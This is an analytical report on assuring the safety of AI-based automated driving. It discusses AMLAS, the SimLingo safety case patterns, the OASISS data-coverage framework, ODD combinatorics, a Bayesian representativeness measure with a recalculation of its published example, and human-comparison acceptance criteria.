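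ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification published in 2025, gives guidance on developing and validating a whole vehicle with Level 3 or Level 4 automation. It is the closest of these documents to a carmaker's ordinary engineering process, and it helps a developer combine functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity in one programme.

### A traffic-sign detector as a worked case

Hawkins, one of the developers of AMLAS, gives a fairly complete argument for a component in his BSI use case. The argument, for a stop-sign detector, has five fragments that follow the work from allocated requirements to verification. The use case is a teaching example, but its details show what a reviewer should question.

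The data fragment has the most to examine. The engineers have about 52,000 photographs in 43 classes of sign and keep a fifth of each class for internal testing. They require equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations, but some wildlife warnings are rare, so they merge these into one class. This balances the dataset, but a detector trained on it cannot distinguish one wildlife warning from another. That is probably harmless, because a driver would slow down for any of them. However, a dataset that merged stop signs with give-way signs would pass the same check, even though drivers must respond to those signs differently.

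Completeness is a bigger problem. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. Photographing each class once in every combination would take 74,304 images, more than the whole dataset. The requirement covers only "viable" combinations, so the shortfall may be much smaller, but somebody has to decide which ones are viable and defend the choice. The engineers found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones. They used generative AI for rain and glare and checked random samples of the results.

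Another requirement limits false detections to 1 per cent of frames. If the camera supplies ten frames a second, an hour without a stop sign contains 36,000 frames, so the detector could make 360 false detections and still comply. The car will avoid braking for them only if its decision software waits until the detector reports the same sign in several frames. The claim about the detector therefore depends on software that the use case does not test. Hawkins goes through the lifecycle once and stops at verification, before anyone has put the detector in a car.

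### The SimLingo patterns

SimLingo is a *vision-language-action* (VLA) model. It takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language and produces driving actions and a commentary in words. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about the instructions. A passenger in the tram city might tell the car to go round a tram whose doors are open.

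Yu and colleagues list five functions of SimLingo, including processing camera images and refusing dangerous instructions. They consider how each could malfunction in nine ordinary situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. Conventional hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong, so they add "safe events", in which the car should follow the instruction. From this they derive two argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. The developer needs both because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first.

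The safety case's top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. Its stated context limits the claim to CARLA, a driving simulator, where SimLingo relies on a camera and the other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Even a finished case would not show whether SimLingo is safe on real streets.

Yu and colleagues offer little evidence for their case. They mention that models of this type score well on CARLA's public leaderboard, which tests driving on set routes, but they don't report how often SimLingo refuses dangerous instructions or follows safe ones. They call the case partial and leave ambiguous and hostile instructions, conflicts between inputs, and the handling of uncertainty for later. Hawkins has measured results, but only for a component with one small job. The developer in the tram city needs measurements of the whole driver, and neither example shows how to provide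 them.

### When the model has no "pedestrian" output

The second stage of AMLAS sets targets for a component's output, but an end-to-end model may have no output that means "pedestrian".

The developer can respond by writing requirements for behaviour, such as that the car must pass open tram doors below a set speed and stop short of anyone in its lane. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, which adapts AMLAS for reinforcement learning. They argue that when a learned controller has complete control of a vehicle, the requirements on the controller are the same as those on the vehicle.

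Imrie and colleagues try this on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. It must succeed in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in no more than 10 per cent of missions. In 500 random trials it reached the goal 60.8 per cent of the time, spent an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones and had a collision in 5.4 per cent of trials. The testers then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6 per cent and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed two of its three requirements. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the training and test plans.

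These results support the approach, because the targeted trials exposed a weakness that the random ones did not. They also show how easily a behavioural requirement can seem settled when it is not. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, so an average of 15.5 does not show that every mission stayed within it. Chance alone can shift a success rate near 60 per cent by about four percentage points in 500 trials and six in 250, so neither the pass nor the failure on success rate is reliable.

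Behavioural tests also reveal little about why a car fails. If the car stops correctly in 499 tram-stop trials and drives past the doors in one, the developer does not know whether the model missed the passenger or misjudged her speed. Without knowing that, the developer will struggle to predict where else the same fault will appear.

Auxiliary outputs can help the safety case. A developer can train the model to mark pedestrians as well as plan a path, and then set a requirement for the marks, but this is useful evidence only if the path depends on them. In a design where the planner receives a list of objects, a tester can delete a pedestrian from the list, leave her in the image and see whether the path changes. If the car still stops, that is good driving, but the planner must be getting its information some other way, so the accuracy of the list is weak evidence about the plan. A commentary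 like SimLingo's needs even more caution, because a model can output the words "stopping for a pedestrian" together with a path that does not stop.

In a mixed design, a separate component checks the learned model, and a detection requirement can apply to this checker. Imrie and colleagues suggest post-shielding, which replaces the model's action with a predefined one that is known to be safe. In driving, few actions can be known in advance to be safe. Braking to a halt, for example, may protect a tram passenger but leave the car across the tram track. Low sun may also cause both the model and the checker to miss the passenger, particularly if they share a camera.

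A safety case for a learned driver must include behavioural requirements, because the car's behaviour can injure people. Auxiliary outputs are useful for diagnosing failures, and checkers for preventing some of them, but neither can replace testing the behaviour of the whole car.

### Burton's assurance gaps and causal models

Somebody writing behavioural requirements must be able to say what safe behaviour is. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019) call this difficulty the *semantic gap*, where the normal conditions for completely specifying what the system should do are missing. Even a seemingly clear requirement such as "give way to tram passengers" leaves an engineer to decide what the car should do about a man at the kerb who may or may not be waiting to cross. The paper also describes a *responsibility gap*, where the normal conditions for holding people morally responsible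 for harm are missing.

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) ask what it would take to assure AI-based systems to a level comparable with conventional safety-critical systems. They analyse the causes of uncertainty in the safety arguments and identify extensions to conventional methods. They expect only that the extensions together "may go some way" towards reducing the gaps in assurance.

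Causal models are a proposal for narrowing the semantic gap. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) describes models that combine logical constraints, probabilities and causal links to represent the conditions in which a system can operate safely. These models are meant to be structured descriptions that people can read and computers can check, whereas Wayve's GAIA generates video of possible scenes.

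Causal links matter because records alone can mislead an engineer about what to change. Suppose the London fleet has more near misses with bus passengers when its cars pass stops slowly. This could be because cars slow down at crowded stops, where near misses are more likely anyway. In causal notation, the records give P(near miss | speed = 10 km/h), the probability of a near miss among cars that happened to be travelling at 10 km/h. The engineer needs P(near miss | do(speed = 10 km/h)), the probability if the developer made every car slow to that speed. A causal model that includes crowding can separate the two, and might justify a low speed limit beside open tram doors even though near misses were more common at low speeds in the records.

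Zou and colleagues also want to use the models to derive safety requirements and to monitor the car as it drives. They illustrate the method with driving examples but do not show that it makes cars safer. If engineers derived requirements from a graph like the one in the NVIDIA paper, which missed the effect of fog, they could leave fog out of the requirements. In June 2026 the University of York cautioned that better prediction does not make a world model ready for safety-critical use, where engineers also need to deal with assumptions, uncertainty and operating limits.

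### Confirmation bias and Assurance 2.0

The best reason to distrust a safety case is that the people who write it usually know what it is supposed to conclude. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that writing a case for safety invites *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for supporting evidence and overlook what does not fit. The standard example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, which had a safety case but caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A developer whose car had driven well in London for two years could easily make the same assumption.

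The method Yu and colleagues propose for SimLingo is open to this objection. For each of the lowest-level claims in the argument, their algorithm searches the system's existing documents for suitable evidence, but it has no step that searches for evidence against the claim.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a remedy called *Assurance 2.0* in 2020. Reviewers record in the safety case itself the reasons a claim might be false, called *defeaters*, and the developer has to answer them. If the developer claims that the car gives way to people leaving trams, a reviewer might object that every actor in the trials was an adult, or that the software has changed since then. The developer can refute a defeater with new evidence, change the car, or narrow the claim. If a doubt remains, the developer can record it as an accepted residual risk, so that the people who approve the release will see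 it.

The paper by Imrie and colleagues contains a good example of an error a reviewer might catch. It uses code 2 for a collision and code 3 for reaching the goal, but its formal version of the requirement to reach the goal uses code 2. Read literally, the formula requires the vehicle to crash in at least 60 per cent of missions. The reported results make sense, so this is probably a slip in the write-up. AMLAS already requires a justification that the formal properties express the intent of the safety requirement, and a reviewer who tried to defeat that justification would find the error in minutes.

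Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that discriminates between a claim and its opposite. One way to measure this is to divide the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a month of supervised rides has a 99 per cent chance of passing without a crash if the software is safe, and a 95 per cent chance if the software is unsafe but the supervisor is alert. The ratio is 1.04, so a crash-free month is very weak evidence that the software is safe. If safe software would pass a set of tram-stop trials 95 per cent of the time, and unsafe software only 5 per cent, a pass has a ratio of 19. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but a developer who made even rough guesses could not present the crash-free month as strong evidence.

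Defeaters help only if someone thinks of them and is free to pursue them. A developer that appoints its own reviewers may end up with lenient ones, and no reviewer can list every doubt about driving on open roads. The tram city's developer should at least recruit some reviewers from outside the company, including local tram drivers who have seen how passengers get off.

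## How does DriveSafeAI test whether the data match the driving domain?

To check a safety case's claim that a learned driver's data contain the conditions that matter, a reviewer needs to know which conditions those are and how much data on each is enough. DriveSafeAI, a research project that Wayve leads with WMG, tries to make this measurable. Its main public result is OASISS, a framework for comparing a developer's training and test data with the place where the car will drive.

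### The project and its public results

Wayve and WMG announced DriveSafeAI in September 2023. The project covers generating scenarios, the architecture of the driving system, evaluating trained models and validating simulation. According to University of Warwick's *Test Scenario*, it is part of a programme funded by the Centre for Connected and Automated Vehicles, a government unit, and delivered with help from Innovate UK and Zenzic. That page puts the project's value at £1.8 million, while University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) gives £1.9 million.

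The project page from Innovate UK Business Connect lists methods, tools, datasets and evidence for an assurance framework among the intended outputs. The framework is meant to work for any system that uses AI, whether modular or end to end. The material published so far covers OASISS itself, a statistical follow-up from WMG and a proposal to the United Nations. Warwick's announcement of OASISS and the follow-up paper explain the method but give no score for Wayve's own data.

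The UN document is WMG's *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025), dated 22 September. Siddartha Khastgir, WMG's head of safe autonomy, presented the framework that week in Geneva to GRVA, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles. The agenda item, GRVA's *Artificial intelligence in vehicles* (2025), lists the proposal under "other submissions". Such a submission puts an idea before regulators, but it does not bind anyone or mean that the UN has adopted the framework.

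### What makes a dataset good enough

OASISS builds on ISO/PAS 8800, which names nine safety-related properties of data. Accuracy, correctness and integrity mostly concern individual records. For example, a record is inaccurate if it labels a tram as a bus, and a recording lacks integrity if it lost frames during copying. Temporality concerns whether the data are still current, which they may not be if the city has rebuilt its tram stops since the recordings. Traceability and verifiability let an assessor trace a clip to its source and check the developer's claims about it. Independence keeps the test data separate from the training data.

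OASISS measures the other two properties, completeness and representativeness. A dataset is *complete* if it contains every relevant kind of condition, and *representative* if those conditions occur in the same proportions as in the target domain. A dataset with one clip of each relevant condition would be complete but probably not representative. A random sample of a thousand trips might be roughly representative but incomplete because it contains no fog.

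Neither property stays fixed, because developers keep changing their data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a lifecycle of collecting, labelling, curating and maintaining a dataset. Many developers run this as a loop, which the paper calls a *data flywheel*. Software flags wrong predictions by the deployed model and labels that look wrong, people or other models relabel those cases, and the developer retrains and re-releases the model. The paper, by engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, proposes that developers turn each property of the data into a measurable requirement and link it to both a safety requirement and test evidence.

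A flywheel is useful because it collects cases that are hard for the model, but this makes the dataset less representative with every turn, since ordinary driving that went well adds little. It can also reduce the test set's independence from the training set. If the developer finds a failure in the test set and adds that clip to the training set, a later pass on that clip is no longer evidence that the model can handle new situations. An assessment like OASISS therefore has to specify which version of the dataset it covers, and the developer has to repeat the assessment when the data change.

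### OASISS step by step

OASISS ("ODD-based AI Safety in autonomous Systems") has three steps. It starts from a description of the conditions the developer designed the car for (the ODD) and the conditions the car may actually meet (the TOD).

To test **completeness**, an assessor checks whether the training and test scenarios include the conditions in both the ODD and the TOD. In the University of Warwick's example, snow in London lies outside the car's ODD but inside its TOD, so the assessor looks for snow in the data.

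MATT3R, a company that sells driving data and reconstructed scenarios, describes the scoring in its blog post *OASISS micro parameters and the real work of safer autonomy*. Each item is scored as present or absent at three levels: the scenario, the values within it, and *micro-parameters*. Micro-parameters are details that a description of an ODD usually leaves out, such as the angle of the light, the wear of the lane markings or how well a pedestrian's coat reflects headlights. For the tram city, the scoring might check whether the data include tram stops, whether passengers at some of those stops step into the traffic lane, and whether some of those passengers wear dark coats.

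A binary score makes gaps easy to find, but a dataset with one clip of a tram stop scores the same on that item as a dataset with ten thousand. The total can also mislead, because a dataset that contains 19 of 20 required items scores 95 per cent whether it lacks trams or a rare type of kerb. MATT3R suggests a sensitivity analysis to give more weight to details that affect the model more, which seems necessary for comparing totals.

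To test representativeness, the assessor compares how often each condition occurs in the data and in the target domain. In Warwick's example, data for a rainy area should reflect how rainfall is distributed over time. MATT3R reports that the framework divides continuous quantities such as rainfall into bins and computes a statistical distance between the two distributions. It also recommends checking combinations of conditions, with expert drivers helping to identify which combinations matter.

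The developer may use an **acceptability argument** to explain why some requirements are not met and offer evidence that the system is safe anyway. For example, the tram city's developer might have no snow recordings and argue that the fleet will return to its depot whenever the forecast mentions snow. A reviewer could reply that forecasts miss some snowfalls, and ask for a test of what the car does when snow starts to settle. The argument has to concern this car and its behaviour, so it can include evidence that the two measurements leave out.

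The third step also keeps the framework from being a checklist that no real dataset could pass. But it lets developers pass with gaps, so the result depends on who judges their explanation and how strictly.

### Why nobody can check every combination

Checking completeness is manageable when the assessor takes one condition at a time. ISO 34503, the standard for describing ODDs, provides a starting list that covers types of road, lanes, junctions, temporary structures, weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Combinations are harder to check, because a car that copes with rain, darkness and glare separately may fail when all three coincide.

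Suppose the tram city's developer describes its domain with 20 factors and divides each into only three levels, such as dry, light rain and heavy rain. That gives 3 to the power of 20, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. If each combination takes ten seconds to simulate, one simulator would need about 1,100 years. A large company could run 10,000 simulators at once and finish in about 40 days. With ten more factors, the same 10,000 simulators would need about 6,500 years. No fleet could record that many combinations on real roads.

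Testers sometimes settle for covering every pair of conditions. The 20 factors have only 1,710 pairs of levels, and each scenario contains 190 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen scenarios are enough. However, MATT3R's example of a likely failure combines night, moderate rain, strong oncoming glare and a partly hidden crossing. A test suite that covers every pair could easily leave out that combination.

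*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that carmakers have long used the *classification tree method*, in which a tester divides the inputs into branches and picks combinations from them. It argues that an ODD is too complex for such structures and proposes probabilistic models instead.

The German Aerospace Center has published a more detailed method. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, reduce the number of combinations before they check the data. They work in aviation, but most of the steps would apply to the tram city:

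1. The engineers group related factors, for instance the type and intensity of precipitation. They have to check that the grouping hides nothing important. Putting rain and snow in one group called "wet" would hide the difference that matters most for braking.
2. They work out which factors depend on each other. Some dependencies follow from physics or from how a machine works. A tram, for example, does not normally open its doors while moving. Others are only statistical, such as the link between fog and the time of day.
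3. They remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant. They may also remove very unlikely ones, if the certification authority agrees.
4. They divide the remaining ranges into bins, with narrower bins where small differences affect safety more.
5. They count how many of the remaining combinations contain at least one scenario, list the empty ones and generate scenarios to fill them.

The paper tries this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is close. Five variables describe an encounter, including the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft and the time until they are closest. The chosen bins for these variables give 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues first drop two variables, the other aircraft's vertical speed and the system's previous advice, which leaves 192,000 combinations. They then apply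 two constraints based on the motion of the aircraft, which leave 76,416. For example, an aircraft that can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute can close a gap of about 530 feet in ten seconds, so with ten seconds left, a gap larger than about 630 feet cannot shrink to the 100 feet that counts as a near collision.

The team then checked 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data against this list. The data covered 2,001 combinations, or 2.62 per cent. This is not surprising, because the earlier simulations were not designed for coverage, but it shows that a dataset's size is a poor measure of its completeness. A developer that reports millions of hours of driving may have recorded the same few thousand combinations repeatedly.

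The reduction also needs more scrutiny than it gets in the paper. Dropping two variables made the space 288 times smaller, while the constraints from physics made it only 2.5 times smaller. The other aircraft's speed was dropped because that aircraft flew level in every scenario, but it may not do so in real encounters. One of the constraints excludes encounters in which the two aircraft are already moving apart, because these are not considered critical. But if the AI wrongly told a pilot who was descending safely below another aircraft to climb, its advice could create a conflict in an encounter of the kind the test left out. An assessor of a self-driving car should look for the same mistake, such as a test suite that ignores cyclists who are moving away from the car, although the car could still hit them if it steered the wrong way.

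Another obstacle to using the method on roads is that it covers factors engineers can place on a scale, such as light or speed, but not purely categorical ones, which Stefani and colleagues leave for separate treatment. A driving domain has many categorical factors, including types of junction, types of road user and whether a tram shares the street.

### How the representativeness measure works

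Once the developer has chosen factors and bins, they test representativeness by comparing two lists of proportions, one for the scenario suite and one for the target domain. The first is easy to get by counting, but nobody knows the second exactly, because it covers all the driving the car will do there.

De Gelder in 2022 and Langner in 2023 measured the distance between such lists before WMG did. Their methods, like OASISS, treat the available real-world data as a reliable picture of the domain. In the follow-up to OASISS, *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) cite these earlier measures and try to account for how little data there may be.

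The method is Bayesian, which means that it starts with an estimate and adjusts it as observations arrive. The starting estimate, or *prior*, has two parts. One is a list of expected proportions, which may come from traffic surveys, weather archives or experts. The other is the *prior strength*, n0, which sets how many observations the starting estimate is worth. If the assessor then observes n situations in the target domain, and k of them fall into a certain category whose expected proportion was y, the new estimate for that category is

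(n0 × y + k) / (n0 + n).

This is the average of a *Dirichlet distribution*, the standard way to describe uncertainty about a list of proportions that add up to one.

Suppose the tram city's weather records suggest that it rains during 20 per cent of driving hours. The developer gives this estimate a strength of 10, then samples 100 hours of driving there and finds rain in 40 of them. The new estimate is (10 × 0.2 + 40) / 110, or about 38 per cent, which is much closer to the rate in the sample than to the rate in the records.

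The next step is to compare this estimate with the suite. *Total variation distance* adds up the differences between the two lists, ignoring their signs, and halves the sum. It runs from 0, when the lists are identical, to 1, when they have no category in common. If rain occurs in 30 per cent of the suite's scenarios, the distance is about 0.08, so about 8 per cent of the scenarios would have to change from dry to wet to match the estimate. The paper also uses *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each list with the average of the two.

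Nobody can say exactly how strong the prior should be, so the method uses a range of strengths. In the rain example, the distance is 0.090 with a strength of 5 and 0.067 with a strength of 20, so the result is an interval from 0.067 to 0.090. A wide interval would mean that the answer depends on the starting estimate and that the developer needs more observations.

An interval of this kind is easy to misread because it reflects only uncertainty about the prior strength. In the rain example, even with the strength fixed at 10, the true share of rainy hours could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 47 per cent. The true distance could then be zero or as much as 0.17, which is far outside the interval. The calculation also assumes that the observations are independent, but rainy hours tend to cluster. As a result, 100 hours from a single rainy week contain much less information than 100 hours spread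 over a year.

The lower end of the interval can also be wrong. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate the distance at the smallest and largest prior strengths and take those two distances as the limits. If 38 per cent of the suite were rainy, the distances at strengths of 5 and 20 would be about 0.010 and 0.013. But at a strength of about 11, the estimate would match the suite exactly and the distance would be zero. This error makes the best case look slightly worse than it is, so it is unlikely to endanger anyone.

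### Recalculating the published example

The paper illustrates the method with five factors (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed), each with two levels, giving 32 categories. The stated target domain is 60 per cent highway and 40 per cent urban, with bad weather more common in the city than on the highway and heavier traffic at night. The suite contains 1,600 invented scenarios and deliberately includes more of the difficult conditions. For example, its designers multiplied the weight of bad weather by 1.4 and of urban roads by 1.3, then rescaled the proportions to add up to one.

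Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report total variation distances from 0.0011 to 0.0045 for prior strengths from 5 to 20. They conclude that the suite is highly representative, with a mismatch below half a per cent. Such a small mismatch is surprising because the suite was deliberately skewed towards difficult conditions.

The explanation seems to be that the example uses the suite to estimate the target domain. The method needs observations from the domain, but the only counts in the example are those of the 1,600 suite scenarios, and the paper uses the same symbol for both. It also explains the growing distance by saying that a stronger prior moves the estimate away from the suite. If the counts are the suite's own, the estimate is a mixture of the stated domain and the suite, and the suite has nearly all the weight. The algebra then reduces to

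reported distance = n0 / (n0 + 1,600) × direct distance,

where the direct distance is the one between the suite and the stated domain. At a prior strength of 10, the multiplier is 10/1,610, or about 0.6 per cent. Almost any suite will look representative after someone multiplies its distance by 0.006.

The paper does not report the direct distance, but calculating it from the printed probabilities and multipliers gives 0.106. About 170 of the 1,600 scenarios would therefore have to move to another category for the suite to match the stated domain. The table compares the published results with those the formula gives for this distance.

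| Prior strength | Multiplier | Distance in the paper | Distance recalculated from its tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0031 | 0.0011 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.0062 | 0.0023 | 0.0007 |
| 20 | 0.0123 | 0.0045 | 0.0013 |

The published distances grow with the multiplier almost exactly as the formula predicts, which supports the explanation. But they are about three and a half times what the printed tables imply. They would require a direct distance of 0.366, and the paper does not explain the difference. Whichever figure is right, the mismatch between the suite and the stated domain is at least 20 times the largest distance in the paper.

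In the extreme case where all 1,600 scenarios showed a car travelling at over 50 km/h on a clear highway by day in light traffic, the direct distance would be 0.87, because that category makes up about 13 per cent of the stated domain. But the procedure in the example, at a strength of 10, would report only 0.005.

This does not invalidate the Bayesian method. If the assessor had observed the target domain separately and found the stated proportions, the method would have returned 0.106 at every prior strength. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues recognise that suites and domain estimates often come from the same limited data, which can hide shared biases, and that they need to address this in future work. The effect can be large, as their own example shows. For the tram city, the developer should estimate the domain from sources it did not use to build the suite, such as the tram operator's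 timetables, the city's traffic counts and weather records.

### When a suite should not match the domain

A distance of 0.106 may be acceptable. The example suite is meant to contain more difficult scenarios than ordinary driving does, and the direct comparison correctly detects this difference. Slow urban driving at night, in bad weather and heavy traffic, makes up 1.7 per cent of the stated domain but 3.2 per cent of the suite, so the tester gets 51 such scenarios instead of 27.

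This conflict is greater for rare dangers. Suppose a passenger steps down into the car's lane in one of every 1,000 situations in the tram city. A representative suite of 1,000 scenarios would contain about one of these. If the car fails in 5 per cent of such situations, the suite would usually miss the problem. The developer should include far more of these scenarios, perhaps 200, even though this makes the suite less representative.

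The developer can then correct the overall result by giving each category its real-world weight. Suppose the car fails 10 of the 200 tram scenarios and 4 of the 800 others. The raw failure rate is 1.4 per cent. If tram scenarios, with a failure rate of 5 per cent, have a weight of 0.001, and the others, with a rate of 0.5 per cent, have a weight of 0.999, the weighted rate for the city is about 0.5 per cent. This would rise to only about 0.6 per cent if the car failed every tram scenario. The developer should therefore report the tram result separately as well, because a failure in a tram scenario may kill someone, while some of the other failures may cause no more than an awkward stop.

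Not every dataset should therefore have to resemble the city. Estimating risk requires a representative list of weights, but a training set may need extra examples of rare events, and a test set certainly does. Warwick describes applying both checks to training and test data together. An assessor should ask what each dataset is for before treating a large distance as a defect.

The developer and the assessor also have to agree on what to count, because the same suite could be close to the domain by one measure and far from it by another. For example, tram stops may make up a tiny share of the distance driven, a larger share of the driving time because cars wait behind trams, and a still larger share of the encounters with pedestrians.

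There is also no agreed limit for the distance. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) proposes a two-stage test for aviation data that partly addresses this. The test first requires a minimum amount of data in each part of the domain, so rare conditions must be represented, and then measures how far the distributions differ. The paper still relies on general rules for what counts as a small difference, and says the test needs limits based on each factor's importance to safety before it could support formal certification. A similar test for cars might tolerate too much data on sunny highways but set a strict minimum for data on open tram doors.

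### Conditions that nobody listed

All these calculations start from a list of factors. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, point out that descriptions of an operating domain depend on people's understanding of how conditions vary. A trained driving network may react to a difference that no person would think to list. For example, the city's trams might carry advertisements with life-size photographs of people, and the network might treat a real passenger standing in front of one as part of the picture.

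A dataset can get a perfect completeness score even if the developer has missed a factor that matters. For example, if a dataset covers all 3.5 billion combinations of 20 factors but includes only one of the three levels of a 21st factor that the developer missed, it would still score 100 per cent while covering at most a third of the combinations that matter.

The micro-parameters in OASISS should help by making the list longer and bringing it closer to what a camera records. Tram drivers and local cyclists could suggest more factors. The developer can also look for clues inside the model. Stefani and colleagues note that two situations with different meanings may end up close together in a network's internal representation. If the network represents a tram with open doors almost exactly as it represents a parked bus, engineers have found a distinction that it may not have learned from the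 data, even if "tram doors" never appeared on their list. This search can reveal missing factors, but finding none does not prove that the list is complete.

### Wayve's part in designing the test

MATT3R credits OASISS to four researchers at WMG and to Eric Barbier of Wayve. Wayve also leads the project and will need to persuade regulators that its own data are good enough, so it has an interest in a test that it can pass.

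It still makes sense to involve Wayve, because its engineers know how their data are organised and where a learned driver tends to fail, and an academic group working alone might design checks that no developer could carry out. Outside researchers can read the published method and criticise it. The University of Warwick says an independent advisory committee will also comment on the approach, though a committee that gives feedback has less power than one that can reject a method.

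The more serious risk is in how a developer applies the framework. The developer may choose the factors, the bin widths and the source of the domain statistics, and each choice can change the score even if the data stay the same. A fleet that avoids the main streets because its safety drivers find the trams stressful will record few trams. If the developer then uses the fleet's records to describe the city, a suite with few trams will look representative. A regulator could prevent much of this by having somebody else set the domain statistics and the bins, and by asking for the score to be recalculated with different ones.

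### Why good data do not make a safe driver

The University of Warwick says that OASISS "will determine whether a self-driving system or product is safe enough" to operate in the real world. This overstates what the two measurements can show, because they assess data, and a developer can still make many mistakes with good data.

Two companies could train learned drivers on the same complete and representative recordings, and their datasets would receive the same scores. But one car might stop for a tram passenger while the other drove on, because its developer used a network that was too small, stopped training too early or compressed the model badly for the car's computer. A scenario in the test set is also no evidence of safe behaviour until someone runs the test and checks the result. Stefani and colleagues make this point about their own method, which counts a combination as covered once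 it has a single scenario, whether or not the system behaves correctly in it. They call coverage necessary for safety but not sufficient.

Training data may not even need to cover every part of the driving domain. Wayve reports that its model has driven, under supervision, in cities that were missing from its training data, and a network that has learned to slow down for bus passengers may do the same for tram passengers. The developer cannot assume this, but can test it. Without tram scenarios in the test data, however, the developer has no direct evidence of how the car behaves around trams, so a gap in the test data needs a stronger justification than a gap in the training data.

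The acceptability argument is the part of OASISS that could connect the data with the driving, since the developer may use it to present evidence of how the car behaves. Warwick describes it mainly as a way to justify leaving some data requirements unmet. A developer whose data met every requirement might therefore present no evidence of the car's behaviour under OASISS, and would have to supply it elsewhere in the safety case.

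The framework would still be useful in the tram city because it would probably show, before the first car arrived, that the London data contain hardly any passengers stepping down from trams. The developer could then record or generate the missing scenes, retrain the model if necessary, and test whether the car stops. The developer would also need to decide how many failures in those tests to accept.

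## How safe is safe enough, and how much driving would show it?

Suppose the car fails one tram-stop trial in 500. Whether that is acceptable can't be calculated, so someone has to choose an *acceptance criterion*, the level of risk or performance the car must meet before release. Most proposed criteria compare the car with human drivers in some way. The developer then has to show that the car meets the criterion, which can take hundreds of millions of miles of driving if the criterion is a rate of deaths.

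### Three standards for release

ISO 26262 defines safety as the *absence of unreasonable risk*. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, makes this the top goal of its safety case. It breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and checks the evidence against those criteria before release. This approach can catch a specific dangerous habit, such as driving past open tram doors, even in a car that rarely crashes. But the definition gives no numerical limit for "unreasonable" risk, so two developers could choose quite different limits and both claim to meet the standard.

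ITF defines a *positive risk balance* as a computer driver being no less safe than a human one, and ideally safer. This is easier to measure, but an average can hide who bears the risk. Suppose human drivers in the tram city seriously injure 100 people over a given distance, ten of them passengers getting off trams. A fleet that seriously injured 60 people over the same distance, 20 of them tram passengers, would cut serious injuries by 40 per cent overall but double them among tram passengers. ITF therefore wants regulators to supplement simple comparisons with like-for-like ones, and to examine how the distribution of risk changes.

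Parity with a *careful and competent driver*, which Britain has written into its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, is a higher bar than parity with the average driver, because average crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Nobody records how many miles careful people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Waymo tests its collision avoidance against a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict, but it has no crash rate for such drivers either. A developer can therefore ask whether a careful driver would have stopped at a particular tram stop, but can hardly ask whether careful drivers would have had as many crashes in a year as its fleet did.

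There is also an argument for a lower bar. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a reply to this kind of reasoning: a drug company cannot avoid the rules on trials by pointing out that patients would die of cancer anyway. He finds both sides compelling. RAND's argument depends on the cars already being safer than people, which the developer has not yet shown before release.

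### Which human drivers?

In *Robot cars won't retire crash-test dummies anytime soon*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, estimated that nearly 7,000 fewer people would have died on US roads in 2014 if every driver had been below the 0.08 per cent alcohol limit. About 32,700 people died that year, so deaths would have been about a fifth lower. A car 10 per cent safer than the average driver would therefore be more dangerous than the average driver would be if nobody drove drunk.

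Location matters even more. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes, excluding freeways, at 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet with three injury crashes per million miles would have a rate 54 per cent higher than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 55 per cent lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco.

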